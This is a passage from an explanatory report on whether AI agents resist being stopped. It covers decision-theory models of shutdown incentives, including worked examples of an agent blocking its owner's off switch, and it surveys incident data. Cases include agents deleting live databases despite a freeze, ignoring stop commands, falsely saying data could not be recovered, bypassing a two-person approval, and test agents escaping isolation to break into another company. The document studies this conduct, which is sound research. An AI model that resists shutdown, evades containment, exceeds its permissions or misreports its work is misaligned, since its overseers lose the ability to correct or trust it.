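One remedy is to ask the owner fewer, larger questions. Anthropic found that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code proposes, but only 3 per cent of its requests to carry out single actions. Users must have rejected some of those plans because of taste rather than danger, but the higher rate suggests that people read plans. The shop agent could show its owner one list at closing time instead of sending forty requests through the night. That list will not cover errors that arise overnight, such as a supplier's misplaced decimal point, so the agent also needs spending limits that hold while she is asleep and an alarm that will wake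 her.

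## Whether having a goal gives an agent a reason to resist being stopped

A cancel button helps the shop's owner only if the agent ordering the groceries leaves it working. In a 1951 radio lecture, the mathematician Alan Turing imagined people keeping thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Stephen Omohundro argued that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to keep running, even if nobody programmed it to want to survive, because it is more likely to reach the goal if it is switched on. Stuart Russell's version is that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In 2015, Soares and colleagues began to turn this argument into mathematics in the paper that defined corrigibility.

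### The argument, premise by premise

The argument has four premises:

- The agent values some outcome.
- A stop would make that outcome less likely.
- The agent can foresee the stop and do something about it.
- Nothing else the agent values outweighs what it would gain by doing so.

If all four are true and the agent does whatever it expects to be best by its own measure, it will try to avoid being stopped.

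Suppose that finishing the night's orders is worth 10 to the shop agent and that a stop would leave it with nothing. There is a 0.2 chance that the owner will stop it. It could block her by changing the password to the app, at a cost of 1 in time and effort. The expected values are

leave the switch alone: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

block it: 10 − 1 = 9.

The agent blocks the switch, although it has no wish to survive and no quarrel with its owner. Blocking removes a 0.2 chance of losing 10, which is worth 2, so it stops paying once it costs more than 2. In general, an agent of this kind blocks a stop when

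cost of blocking < chance of a stop × value lost if it is stopped.

A designer can therefore remove the agent's incentive to block the switch by making the switch hard to reach. If the owner stopped the agent on only one night in twenty, the agent would gain just 0.5 by blocking the switch, so it would leave the switch alone.

The argument does not assume that the agent acts without human intervention. Suppose the owner approves every order, so the agent has no operational autonomy, but the agent writes the summaries she reads. It has the same reason to avoid being stopped, and it could act on that reason by wording the summaries so that she sees nothing wrong. The payroll program that runs itself every month has operational autonomy but no such reason, because it cannot foresee anything. Working unattended may give an agent more chances to block a stop, and so make blocking one easier, but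 it does not give the agent a reason to do so.

### How many goals favour staying on

Omohundro's claim covers most goals, and some researchers have tried to prove it by counting them. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) discusses a well-known result of this kind. In its example, an agent can enter one of two rooms, each with further options, or be off permanently, which leaves it only one possible future. If the agent could end up in any of four other states, and a designer assigned values to all five at random, being off would be best only one time in five.

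Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar extended the idea to trained agents in 2023. They assumed that an agent is equally likely to have learned any goal that fits its training, and considered a situation the training did not cover. For any goal that would lead the agent to shut down there, they constructed another by swapping the value of being off with the value of some other state to which the agent can keep returning. The new goal fits the training just as well, and an agent that has it and cares enough about the future will prefer to stay on. Each additional state of this kind gives another such goal, so the share of goals that favour shutting down approaches zero as the number of these states grows.

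In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) rejects the assumption that all these goals are equally likely. A person who has learned not to steal will probably not steal an albino snake, even if she has never seen one. Similarly, an agent that has learned to accept cancelled bread orders will probably accept a cancelled order for pumpkins. The counting argument describes an agent whose training taught it nothing about the new situation. How closely real agents resemble that agent depends on how well their training carries over, which has to be measured and can't be settled by counting goals.

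Thorstad also questions the premise that nothing else outweighs the gain, since an agent may have several goals, including respect for what people want. If the shop agent puts a value of 1.5 on leaving its owner's switch alone, blocking lowers its payoff by 2.5 in all. It gets 7.5 by blocking and 8 by complying, so it complies. Resistance therefore doesn't follow from one goal alone, and anyone who predicts it has to say what else the agent values and how much.

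However, a fixed aversion to blocking the off switch can be outweighed when the stakes are high enough. If the Christmas orders are worth 100 to the agent, leaving the switch alone is worth 80 and blocking it is worth 97.5. An agent that left the switch alone all autumn would therefore block it in December by changing the password.

Thorstad's main concern is the use of the argument to predict catastrophe. That prediction requires showing that agents would resist being stopped even when carrying on would lead to disaster, but a disaster would ruin many of the goals an agent might have. For example, an agent that wants a shop to prosper gains nothing by staying on if that causes the shop to burn down.

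### An agent that is unsure what its owner wants

A stop can even help an agent whose goal is to serve its owner, if she knows something that it doesn't. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this case with one robot and one person. The robot tries to maximise the value of the result to the person, but is unsure what that value is. It can act at once without consulting her, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also announce the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

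Suppose a wholesaler offers the shop a job lot of frozen food. The agent thinks there is a 0.6 chance that buying it would be worth 10 to the owner and a 0.4 chance that it would cost her 20. Acting at once is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = 6 − 8 = −2.

If it waits for an owner who always judges correctly, she allows the good purchase and prevents the bad one:

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person always judges correctly, waiting for her decision is never worse for the robot than the alternatives. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, however confident it is. With a 0.99 chance of a good purchase, acting at once is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9. The robot gains because her decision gives it information about whether the purchase is good. Lightning could also switch the robot off, but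 it is no more likely to strike when the purchase is bad, so the robot would have no reason to wait for it.

The result changes if the owner makes mistakes. Suppose she is wrong one time in four, whether the purchase is good or bad. The table shows each choice's expected value to her at different levels of the agent's confidence.

| Agent's belief that the purchase is good | Act at once | Wait for an owner who is always right | Wait for an owner who is wrong one time in four |
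|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 6.25 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 7.5 |

An agent that is 60 per cent sure should still wait for its owner, but one that is 90 per cent sure does better to bypass her. An agent that is certain of its goal gains nothing by waiting even if the owner is always right, and loses if she might be wrong. If she approves everything unread, waiting is worth −2 to the agent that is 60 per cent sure, the same as acting, so it should not offer to buy the job lot at all.

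For a robot whose belief about the value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived the advantage of waiting over the best alternative:

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(C).

Here π is the probability that the person allows an action, which depends on the action's value, and E[π′] is the average rate at which that probability rises with the value. P(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The gain from waiting, σ² × E[π′], grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely her decisions follow the true value. The robot's expected loss if she overruled it at random is |μ| × P(C). A robot that is confident in its estimate and expects her decisions to be erratic will disable the switch.

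An agent should sometimes resist being stopped. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not show the child an off switch. But the same reasoning would let an agent overrule a sensible owner if it wrongly thought the owner's judgment was as poor as a toddler's.

Designers cannot solve this by making an agent as doubtful as possible. In simulations, a robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched its evidence. Extra doubt made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

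The model also assumes that the robot can learn what the person wants only through the off switch. If the shop agent could learn the same thing from the owner's email, it might disable the switch, read the email and then decide. The agent must also consider the right possibilities. If it is unsure whether she wants more profit or more variety but doesn't consider that she might want to close, it could treat each cancelled order as evidence for the other goal and keep ordering all night.

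Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, studied a version in which the robot learns from the person's choices. They proved that if she is reasonable but fallible, the robot will stay under her supervision only if it keeps track of its own uncertainty rather than producing a single best guess. They also saw a problem with making people choose between two answers they cannot compare, as developers do when collecting preferences to train language models. Someone forced to choose this way may choose differently the next time, and the robot may conclude that she is irrational and therefore less worth waiting for.

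### Learning to avoid the red button

An agent can also come to avoid interruptions without thinking about its owner. In 2016 Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, described a robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying one in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person switches the robot off and carries it indoors. If the robot counts the interrupted trips, going outside earns 0.5 on average, so it learns to stay inside and sort, which nobody intended.

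Orseau and Armstrong call a learning agent safely interruptible if interruptions do not change what it learns to do in the long run. It should come to behave as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. To make this exact, let π be the agent's own policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, and let π_INT be the policy that the operator imposes during an interruption. In situation s the agent follows

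π_INT with probability θ × I(s), and π otherwise.

I(s) is the operator's rule for when to interrupt, and θ is the probability that an interruption takes effect. The agent is safely interruptible if, whatever I and π_INT are, θ can rise to 1 over time in such a way that, with probability 1,

V* − V → 0.

V* is the expected reward of the best policy for the uninterrupted task, and V is the expected reward of the agent's own policy, both calculated from the situations the interrupted agent encounters.

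The property depends on how the agent learns. Suppose the shop agent can use its regular supplier, for a reward of 6, or open a wholesaler's site, where the best purchase brings 10. Half the times that it opens the site, the owner forces it to close the page, which brings nothing. Two standard learning methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both keep an estimate of the reward that each action leads to. After every step they move the estimate for the last action towards a target:

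Q-learning: reward + γ × estimate for the best next action

Sarsa: reward + γ × estimate for the next action actually taken.

The discount γ, here 0.9, makes later rewards count for less. Opening the page brings no reward itself. Under Q-learning, the target for opening it is 0.9 × 10 = 9 whether or not the owner then closes it, so the agent still prefers the wholesaler. Under Sarsa, the target is 9 half the time and 0 the other half, or 4.5 on average. That is less than 6, so the agent learns to avoid the site where its owner interrupts it. The remedy is to calculate Sarsa's target from the action the agent's own policy would have chosen, instead of the one the owner forced on it.

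The effect of a stop also depends on whether it replaces the agent's action or cancels the result. Closing the page replaces the agent's choice, so the learning method records that the agent closed the page. If the owner instead let the purchase go through and then cancelled it with the wholesaler, the agent would record that it had bought something and received nothing, and even Q-learning would teach it to avoid such purchases.

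The guarantee requires the stop button to be less reliable early on. If interruptions always took effect, the agent might never explore what lies beyond them, so Orseau and Armstrong deliberately let some fail, which few shop owners would accept even if failures were rare. One of their schedules sets the probability that an interruption works at θ = 1 − c/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has been in the situation and c is a constant between 0 and 1. With c = 1, the button works half the time on the fourth visit, 90 per cent of the time on the hundredth and 99 per cent on the ten-thousandth. With c = 0.01, it works 99 per cent of the time from the start, but the agent learns much more slowly.

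An agent that takes account of interruptions may avoid them. In Orseau and Armstrong's proof, an agent can earn 0.9 a step by staying where it is, or 1 a step by moving somewhere an operator may force it into an action worth nothing. With a discount of 0.5, moving is worth 2 if nobody interrupts, and staying is worth 1.8. If interruptions succeed at least half the time, moving is worth no more than 1.75, so the agent stays. Q-learning avoids this result because the agent never counts the interruptions, so the premise that it can foresee a stop does not hold. The premise need not hold for very capable agents either, since Orseau and Armstrong prove that even an ideal learner, which would need too much computation for any real computer, can be safely interruptible.

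### Three theorems about a shutdown button

What if the agent knows exactly what the button does? Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, looked for preferences that would lead such an agent to leave it alone. He does not require the agent to maximise expected value. It need only act as if it had beliefs and preferences that meet some modest conditions, such as preferring a higher chance of a better result. It can leave the button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to cause a press. Thornley proved three theorems, which in rough terms are these:

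- An agent that prefers the button to remain unpressed will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers a press will try to cause it.
- An agent that discriminates finely enough between outcomes to be useful will often have one of those two preferences.
- An agent that is patient enough to be useful will pay a cost now to influence the button later, and the more patient it is, the more it will pay.

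The theorem about fine discrimination shows why an agent's indifference to being shut down won't last. Suppose a designer sets the shop agent's values so that it is exactly indifferent between finishing the night's orders and shutting down. If the price of milk then falls by a penny, finishing becomes slightly better and the agent wants the button left unpressed, while a penny's rise makes it want to be switched off. Soares and colleagues had tried to build agents with this kind of indifference, a balance that *Absolutist AI* (2023) describes as nearly impossible to strike.

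An agent that discounts the future more heavily is easier to stop, but it also cares less about later results that its owner wants. Suppose that blocking a stop ten days from now would be worth 2 to the agent on that day. If it discounts the future by 10 per cent a day, it would give up at most 2 × 0.9¹⁰ = 0.70 today to block the stop. If it discounts by only 1 per cent a day, it would give up as much as 2 × 0.99¹⁰ = 1.81. The more impatient agent would also care little about having turkeys in ten days' time, even if its owner wants them for Christmas.

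An agent that is certain to leave the shutdown button alone must violate at least one of Thornley's conditions. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, is not a counterexample, because it doesn't know that people can switch it off and couldn't stop them if it did. Thornley calls it shutdownable for that reason, but points out that developers are now building agents that understand more of the world and can act in it.

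Thorstad disputes the condition that the agent cares only about results and not about whether it interfered with the button along the way. He compares the agent to his dog, who would rather eat something foul on the pavement than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent may prefer to keep running but still prefer to shut down if asked. As in the off-switch game, the request also gives the agent evidence that continuing might do serious harm.

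Thorstad's argument is good when applied to an agent that cares what people want and has already received the request to stop. It is less convincing for an agent that acts beforehand, for example by changing the password so that the request never arrives, because that agent has no request to learn from or disobey. Thornley thinks it would be hard to train an agent to dislike interfering with the shutdown button. Thorstad replies that this training would be necessary only if the agent were otherwise inclined to cause disasters and ignore warnings about them.

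### An agent with no preference about when it stops

Thornley's own proposal, set out in *The Shutdown Problem: Incomplete Preferences as a Solution*, is to drop the condition that the agent can compare all its options. Someone who is indifferent between two jobs will take whichever one offers an extra hundred pounds, but someone who cannot compare being a nurse with being a sailor may still be unable to choose after such an offer. Decision theorists call this a preferential gap.

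Thornley wants agents to have such a gap between any two courses of events in which shutdown comes at different times. The shop agent would still prefer a good night of orders to a bad one if shutdown came at the same time in both. It would have no preference between shutting down tonight and shutting down on Friday.

The agent in the earlier example loses 1 point if it tries to block a stop. If the stop happens anyway, it ends with −1 instead of 0. If there is no stop, it ends with 9 instead of 10. Trying to block leaves it worse off in both cases. The only advantage of blocking is a higher chance of the longer run, and an agent with no preference between the shorter and longer runs does not count that as a gain, so blocking is not worthwhile. If the agent lost nothing by blocking, this reasoning would not rule it out.

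To train such agents, Thornley suggests giving them less reward for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length. In experiments that Thorstad describes, Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) tried this with small agents that collect coins on a grid, where moving onto a certain square makes the game last longer. They measured neutrality as

−Σ P(l) × log₂ P(l),

where P(l) is the probability that the run lasts l steps. With two possible lengths, the score is 0 if the agent always chooses the same one and 1 if it chooses each equally often. They measured usefulness by the number of coins an agent collects compared with the most it could collect in a run of that length. The trained agents came close to the top score on both.

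Thorstad objects that this measure of usefulness hides a loss. Suppose a short run contains one coin and a long run ten. An agent that always extends the game collects ten, while a neutral agent collects 5.5 on average, yet both get the top score on this measure. The gap can be arbitrarily large. In the shop, if the agent's hosting subscription ran out at midnight with half the orders still to place, a neutral agent would have no preference for renewing it, and the owner would end up with less bread. But the loss arises only when the agent controls how long it runs, and an owner who worries about being able to stop it might rather renew the subscription herself.

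An agent with a preferential gap might not keep it. Suppose it prefers ten loaves to nine but cannot compare either with a tray of rolls. It might swap ten loaves for the rolls and then the rolls for nine loaves, leaving it worse off. In *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth and David Lorell argued that agents with incomplete preferences will tend to make commitments, or change themselves, in ways that fill the gaps. The shop agent might then acquire a preference about when it stops. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proves that such agents need not make choices that leave them worse off by their own standards. For instance, an agent can avoid ending up with nine loaves by refusing anything it likes less than something it has already given up. This removes one pressure to fill the gaps, but it doesn't show that an agent will develop gaps during training.

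### Ranking the stop above the task, or making it the goal

Benavoli and colleagues address the problem of an agent that obeys stop instructions until it has a large enough task, such as filling a rush of Christmas orders. If obeying a stop has only finite value, a large enough task will outweigh it. They therefore give the shutdown instruction lexical priority. The agent first compares its options by whether they obey the instruction, and considers the task only to choose between options that are equal on that count. No amount of task value can then make up for ignoring a stop. The agent must prefer to shut down when its owner has asked it to and to stay on when she has not, and Benavoli and colleagues concede that this is hard to learn from examples of people's choices.

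Strict priority has its own problems. Even a tiny difference between blocking and complying in the chance of obeying decides what the agent does, so it might spend the whole night making its off switch one part in a million more reliable. *Absolutist AI* warns that an agent under absolute duties will be motivated to look for loopholes in them, so designers must still define the duties precisely and train the agent to accept them. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that an agent with a similar ranking is corrigible over a single step. It also proves that corrigibility and benefit to people are logically independent, so an agent may accept every correction and still do harm between corrections.

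Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, goes further and proposes making shutdown the agent's main goal. He would put the system inside two nested sandboxes, or closed computing environments. The outer one is as strong as its builders can make it. The inner one is deliberately weak, and a system that breaks out of it finds a button that shuts the system down. Any ability that would worry the builders should be enough for the system to escape the inner sandbox. If they feared unrestricted web access, for example, they could set up a website that shuts the system down when it visits. A system too weak to reach the button pursues its second goal, being useful.

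*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) objects that an agent that seeks its own shutdown is fairly safe but not much use. Conitzer answers that the shutdown button is meant to be out of reach for any system that is safe to use, and he expects that a well-designed system would soon give up looking for it and get on with its work. He also notes that the plan could go wrong if the system first created other AI systems to make sure it stayed off, or if people reacted to each shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox and trying again.

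Conitzer offers an informal proof that developers would never build a dangerous system under his plan, but it rests on strong assumptions. Systems must become able to reach the button before they gain any dangerous ability. Developers must test a system at that intermediate stage, the system must press the button at once, and the developers must then stop building stronger ones. No choice of goals for the system can guarantee that they would stop. Perez judges that the engineering work on resistance as a whole has made real progress but has not produced a robust solution.

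### Agents that maximise nothing, and stops that they misread

All of these results treat the agent as having stable preferences or estimates and acting on them, which may be a poor description of an LLM agent. Conitzer points out that a language model's output depends on its training and any higher-level instructions as well as the goal in its prompt. A model trained always to complete its objectives might put off the shutdown he asks for until it had finished its second task.

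If an agent lacks consistent preferences, it may not have a reason to resist being stopped, which weakens the instrumental argument. The reassuring results are weaker too, because the agent may not treat its owner's "stop" as information about what she wants, and it may obey one wording and ignore another.

Safe interruptibility is hard to apply here as well. The model in an LLM agent usually doesn't learn while it works, so it does not learn from an interruption to avoid later ones. But developers do train models by reinforcement learning before release, and the common methods learn from the rewards of runs that actually took place, as Sarsa does. If a stopped run earns no reward, this training could favour behaviour that makes stops less likely. Orseau and Armstrong's proofs do not cover such models. Their proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa apply to agents that keep their estimates in simple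 tables, and their proof for an ideal learner applies to an agent that nobody could build.

The results also differ in how much the agent must understand. A Q-learning agent does not need to know that it has an owner. The robot in the off-switch game must recognise that the person pressing the switch is judging its plan, and Thornley's agent must know what the button does and how to affect it. An LLM agent may understand much less. When the shop's owner cancels an order, the agent might receive only a message that the connection has closed, take it for a network fault and place the order again. If she looks only at the list of orders, she cannot tell this mistake from resistance.

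## What happened when people tried to stop automated systems

Much like the shop owner with her list of orders, researchers who study AI incidents seldom learn what went on inside a system, because they work mostly from press reports. The reports do usually show whether anybody stopped the system. In *The Law of Stop*, which also surveys the laws on stopping AI, Perez checked more than a thousand incidents to see whether anybody had.

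The incidents come from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms that would not have happened without an AI system. Perez used the May 2026 version and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately code 1,400 incidents from the same instructions. Perez settled their disagreements by rules written in advance, but personally decided those that involved an agent or physical harm. After Perez removed incidents in which AI played only an incidental part, 1,213 remained.

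### Four incidents in five with no stop

In 972 of these incidents, about 80 per cent, nothing stopped the system. In 2016, for example, a security robot patrolling a Silicon Valley shopping mall collided with a small child and resumed its patrol once the path was clear. The mall docked its robots within days, but Perez does not count withdrawing a system after the harm is complete as a stop.

In the other 241, a company withdrew the system in 76 cases, a regulator or other official body ordered a halt in 58, a court did so in 41, and a platform or cloud provider cut the system off in 34. Only 32 stops came from a technical cutoff inside the system, the kind of stop button most people would picture. Many of the other stops ended the use of a product rather than a single run. For instance, the US aviation regulator grounded every Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 after flight-control software had contributed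 to two fatal crashes.

Perez also sorted the incidents by autonomy. A non-agentic system produces an output for a person to use, an assistive system helps a person decide, and an agentic system pursues an objective over several steps with little supervision. Perez gives the stop rates and the number of cases in which a stop was possible but missing. The other counts in the table are calculated from these.

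| Kind of system | Incidents | Something stopped it | A stop was available but nobody used it | A stop was possible but missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-agentic | 883 | 155 (18%) | 190 | 538 |
| Assistive | 210 | 48 (23%) | 103 | 59 |
| Agentic | 120 | 38 (32%) | 47 | 35 |

More autonomous systems are stopped more often. When Perez controlled for the type of harm, the odds of a stop were about three times as high for agentic systems as for non-agentic ones. This does not show that autonomy makes a system easier to stop. Two thirds of the agentic incidents involved physical harm, and a regulator can take a whole fleet off the road, as California did when it suspended Pony.ai's permit for driverless tests in 2021, whereas a faked video may have done most of its damage before anyone can act. Perez leaves open whether institutions are warier of autonomous machines or the machines are more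 dangerous.

When a system could have been made stoppable but wasn't, Perez asked whether people lacked the technical means to stop it or the legal authority to use means that already existed. For non-agentic systems, they lacked the authority in 87 per cent of cases. American courts, for example, kept using COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, after critics had documented its errors and racial bias, because no institution existed to suspend or withdraw it. For agentic systems, people lacked the technical means in 30 of 35 cases.

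Only six of those 30 cases involved software agents like the one in the shop. Fifteen involved vehicles and eight involved robots, and in some of them the missing technology was a way to detect danger. In a fatal crash in 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white lorry trailer that its cameras did not distinguish from a bright sky. Perez classes the crash as a technical gap because no system existed that would have recognised the trailer and braked. But the car had a brake pedal and a driver. Wang and colleagues, who also studied the crash, report that his hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of the 37 minutes that Autopilot was engaged, despite thirteen warnings. A coder could reasonably have put the crash in the category of stops that were available but unused.

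In the largest group of agentic incidents, 47 of the 120, somebody could have stopped the system but nobody did. Riders on the escalator in Somerville likewise passed the stop button without pressing it.

The two models often disagreed about such distinctions. They gave the same answer on what stopped the system in 80 per cent of incidents, and on whether a stop would have been possible in 60 per cent. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.46 and 0.32 respectively, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa tends to be low when most cases fall into one category, as they do here. Perez also rechecked 24 incidents on which the models had agreed, chosen because they were hard, and changed five. The classification by autonomy was the least reliable, so the differences between the three rows of the table are less certain than the overall figure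 of 80 per cent.

Perez's rules are also hard to apply consistently. Under them, the mall's withdrawal of its robots was not a stop, but Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in 2018 was. The database includes only reported failures. If an operator notices a bad order and quietly cancels it, no journalist writes about it, so people probably stop more than 20 per cent of failures.

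### How autonomy changes the way a stop fails

Wang and colleagues used human coders and fewer categories, sorting 695 incidents from the same database and one other into two groups by autonomy. In the 453 low-autonomy incidents, a person took part in everything the agent contributed. In the 242 high-autonomy incidents, the agent made and carried out decisions while a person delegated, approved or watched. Two coders independently coded a fifth of the incidents and agreed almost perfectly on autonomy (kappa = 0.95).

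Of the twelve kinds of failure they identified, three concern stopping. An incident can appear in more than one row.

| Kind of failure | Low autonomy (453 incidents) | High autonomy (242 incidents) |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient control: people cannot easily pause, redirect or constrain the agent | 45 (10%) | 36 (15%) |
| No timely intervention: the failure is visible, but there is no real chance to stop it before it takes effect | 6 (1%) | 54 (22%) |
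| Intervention or handoff failure: people try to stop the agent or pass control to a person, and do not regain control | 25 (6%) | 17 (7%) |

The percentages are shares of each column's incidents. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from the size of the differences, because the counts reflect what the press covered and because the high-autonomy incidents are mostly more recent. They also checked 280 incidents that their search had passed over and found that 23 belonged in the study.

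Even so, lack of time is probably a bigger problem with agents that work alone. An agent that takes twenty steps between contacts with its user can do damage at any step. Failed attempts to stop a system make up a similar share of both groups, and they can happen even when the system has little autonomy. A German man's Amazon Alexa voice assistant began playing loud music at two in the morning while he was out. He could not stop it from his phone, and it played until the police entered his flat and unplugged it.

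An attempt to stop an agent can fail because there is no time, because the message does not reach or constrain the agent, or because the agent resists. Three cases from 2025 and 2026 show how to tell these causes apart. All three are known mainly from the accounts of the people affected.

### No time: the PocketOS database

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, a coding agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of a system used for testing. The agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The next day, the company's founder, Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent had sent a single request to Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data.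 The request deleted the live database and all the backups stored with it. "It took 9 seconds," he wrote. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

The agent could do this because of the access token it used, a kind of password for programs. Wang and colleagues report that the token was meant for managing internet domains but also allowed programs to delete live data, and that nothing about it indicated this.

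The shop owner needed ninety seconds to find her phone and open the app, so she would have been more than a minute too late even if she had seen the request go out and understood it at once. A faster stop button would probably not have helped much, because ending the agent's loop would not have recalled a request that Railway had already accepted. The useful places for a check were before the agent sent the request, or at Railway, which could have delayed the deletion or asked a person to confirm it.

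Crane asked the agent to explain, and it listed the safety rules it had broken. The Freedom of the Press Foundation quotes part of the reply: "I guessed instead of verifying." A language model writes such a reply from the record of the conversation, as it does any other, so the reply may not describe what caused the deletion, although many reports called it a confession. The list does suggest that the agent had been given rules against destructive actions and that nothing outside the model enforced them. Nobody had time to send a command to stop, so the agent's ability to understand one made no difference.

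Wang and colleagues describe another case where the harm was done before anyone could react. Someone tricked a financial firm's agent into exporting 45,000 customer records by phrasing the request as routine administration. The firm did not require approval before the export, and its system logged the operation only after the data had gone.

### Messages that did not reach or bind the agent

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software from a user's descriptions. He had declared a "code and action freeze", meant to prevent any change to live systems. The agent deleted his live database anyway. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

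Lemkin discovered the deletion afterwards, on the ninth day of his experiment, according to Tom's Hardware, so he had no chance to interrupt it. Unlike Crane, however, he had intervened beforehand by ordering the freeze. It failed because it was only an instruction, and no technical control enforced it. Wang and colleagues observe that people often type a constraint into the same channel as their requests, where it has no higher standing than anything else they type. If Replit had blocked write access to the database during a freeze, the agent could not have deleted anything, even if it had misunderstood Lemkin completely.

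The agent then told Lemkin that he could not get the data back. According to Vanlightly's blog, he tried a rollback anyway and it worked. The Stack notes that Replit's documentation described the rollback feature as covering database changes. Believing the agent would have kept Lemkin from undoing the damage, which an agent resisting correction might intend. But a simple error explains the reply just as well, since language models often state false things confidently and nothing in these accounts suggests a purpose that losing the data would have served. Either way, Lemkin could not rely on the agent's account of what he could still undo.

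In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was using OpenClaw, an agent running on a computer in her home, to sort her email. TechBriefly (2026) reports that she told it to suggest messages to archive or delete, and "don't action until I tell you to". It had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, but when she connected it to her real one, it began rapidly deleting messages. She sent stop commands from her phone, but the deletions continued. "I had to RUN to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb," she wrote on X, where she also posted screenshots. Ending the program on that computer stopped the agent.

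Two separate messages failed. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* gives Yue's explanation for the loss of the first, the order to wait for approval. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when the record of a job grows too long, the harness replaces part of it with a summary, a step engineers call compaction. Yue said that her instruction disappeared in this way. After the compaction, the order was no longer in the text the model worked from, so the agent was not disregarding it. The test inbox was smaller, which may be why the problem had not shown up there.

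The accounts do not explain why her later commands failed. The commands may have waited in a queue while the harness carried out a batch of deletions, or the model may have received them and carried on. Either way, ending the program, unlike typing commands, did not depend on the model. The accounts also differ about the damage. The database's title describes the agent as trying to delete the emails, while TechBriefly and Wang and colleagues report that it deleted more than 200. Wang and colleagues call the deletion irreversible.

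Wang and colleagues found that people who regained control usually did so as Yue did, by means other than the channel they used to instruct the agent. They unplugged it, used another device or called an administrator. Even then, some effects continued. An Australian telecommunications company's bot kept mistakenly sending out technicians while staff tried to stop it, and stopping it did not recall those already on the road.

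A safeguard outside the conversation can also fail if the agent has permission to bypass it. Amazon normally required two people to approve changes to its live systems. In December 2025 an engineer assigned the company's coding agent, Kiro, to fix a bug, and the agent inherited the engineer's elevated access. Those permissions let Kiro bypass the two-person check, and it deleted and recreated an environment, taking one of Amazon's cloud services in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours.

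### Resistance in the incident record

None of these cases is good evidence that a system resisted correction. Perez looked for this specifically and coded only two of the 1,213 incidents as a system resisting a stop. In 2022 a police officer in San Francisco pulled over a robotaxi operated by Cruise, and the car drove off. In 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting remarks about a political subject into unrelated answers, and its operators' first attempts to correct it failed.

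Even these two cases are doubtful. The car may have moved off without detecting that the officer wanted it to stay. A chatbot that keeps producing unwanted text after a repair may show only that the repair did not work. Perez coded outcomes from reports, and an outcome of this kind looks the same whether the system was avoiding correction or had failed to register it.

A low count is weak reassurance, because successful resistance might never reach an incident database. If a shop agent hid its actions well, its owner would have nothing to report. Perez's snapshot also predates the most serious case so far. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were taking a test of their hacking abilities with reduced safeguards. They were supposed to work in isolation, but found a way to communicate, reached the open internet and tried to evade the program that scored them. About 700 of them broke into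 the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI took another four days to trace it to its own agents.

The agents defeated measures meant to contain them, and Perez treats the episode as proof that agents outside the laboratory now act strategically to avoid being stopped. But Perez's account does not describe the agents resisting an order to halt, and the people with the authority to stop them did not yet know there was anything to stop. The episode does show that agents can get past limits their operators rely on, which would make them harder to stop if they ever did resist.

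### Laboratory evidence and the problem of tests

In laboratory tests, some language models have sometimes resisted being shut down. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025 to judge how far such findings can be trusted. Three of the researchers independently rated each study on whether it measured what it claimed to, whether it measured all of it, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. The team rated self-preservation "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not how likely the behaviour is. Only two of the studies addressed self-preservation, both used artificial situations, and the models may have been playing a role or following instructions.

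Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Shadow Self*, tried to make the situations more ordinary. Their benchmark, IMPRESS, has thousands of generated scenarios in which nobody asks for anything harmful. Each scenario gives the agent a job, some tools and a motive that might tempt it into a risky action, such as deceiving somebody or disclosing private data. A separate language model judges whether the agent took that action. Across 21 models, agents took the risky action in 20.9 per cent of scenarios. The figure was 15.8 per cent where the motive was to avoid being shut down and 26.0 per cent where it was to save effort.

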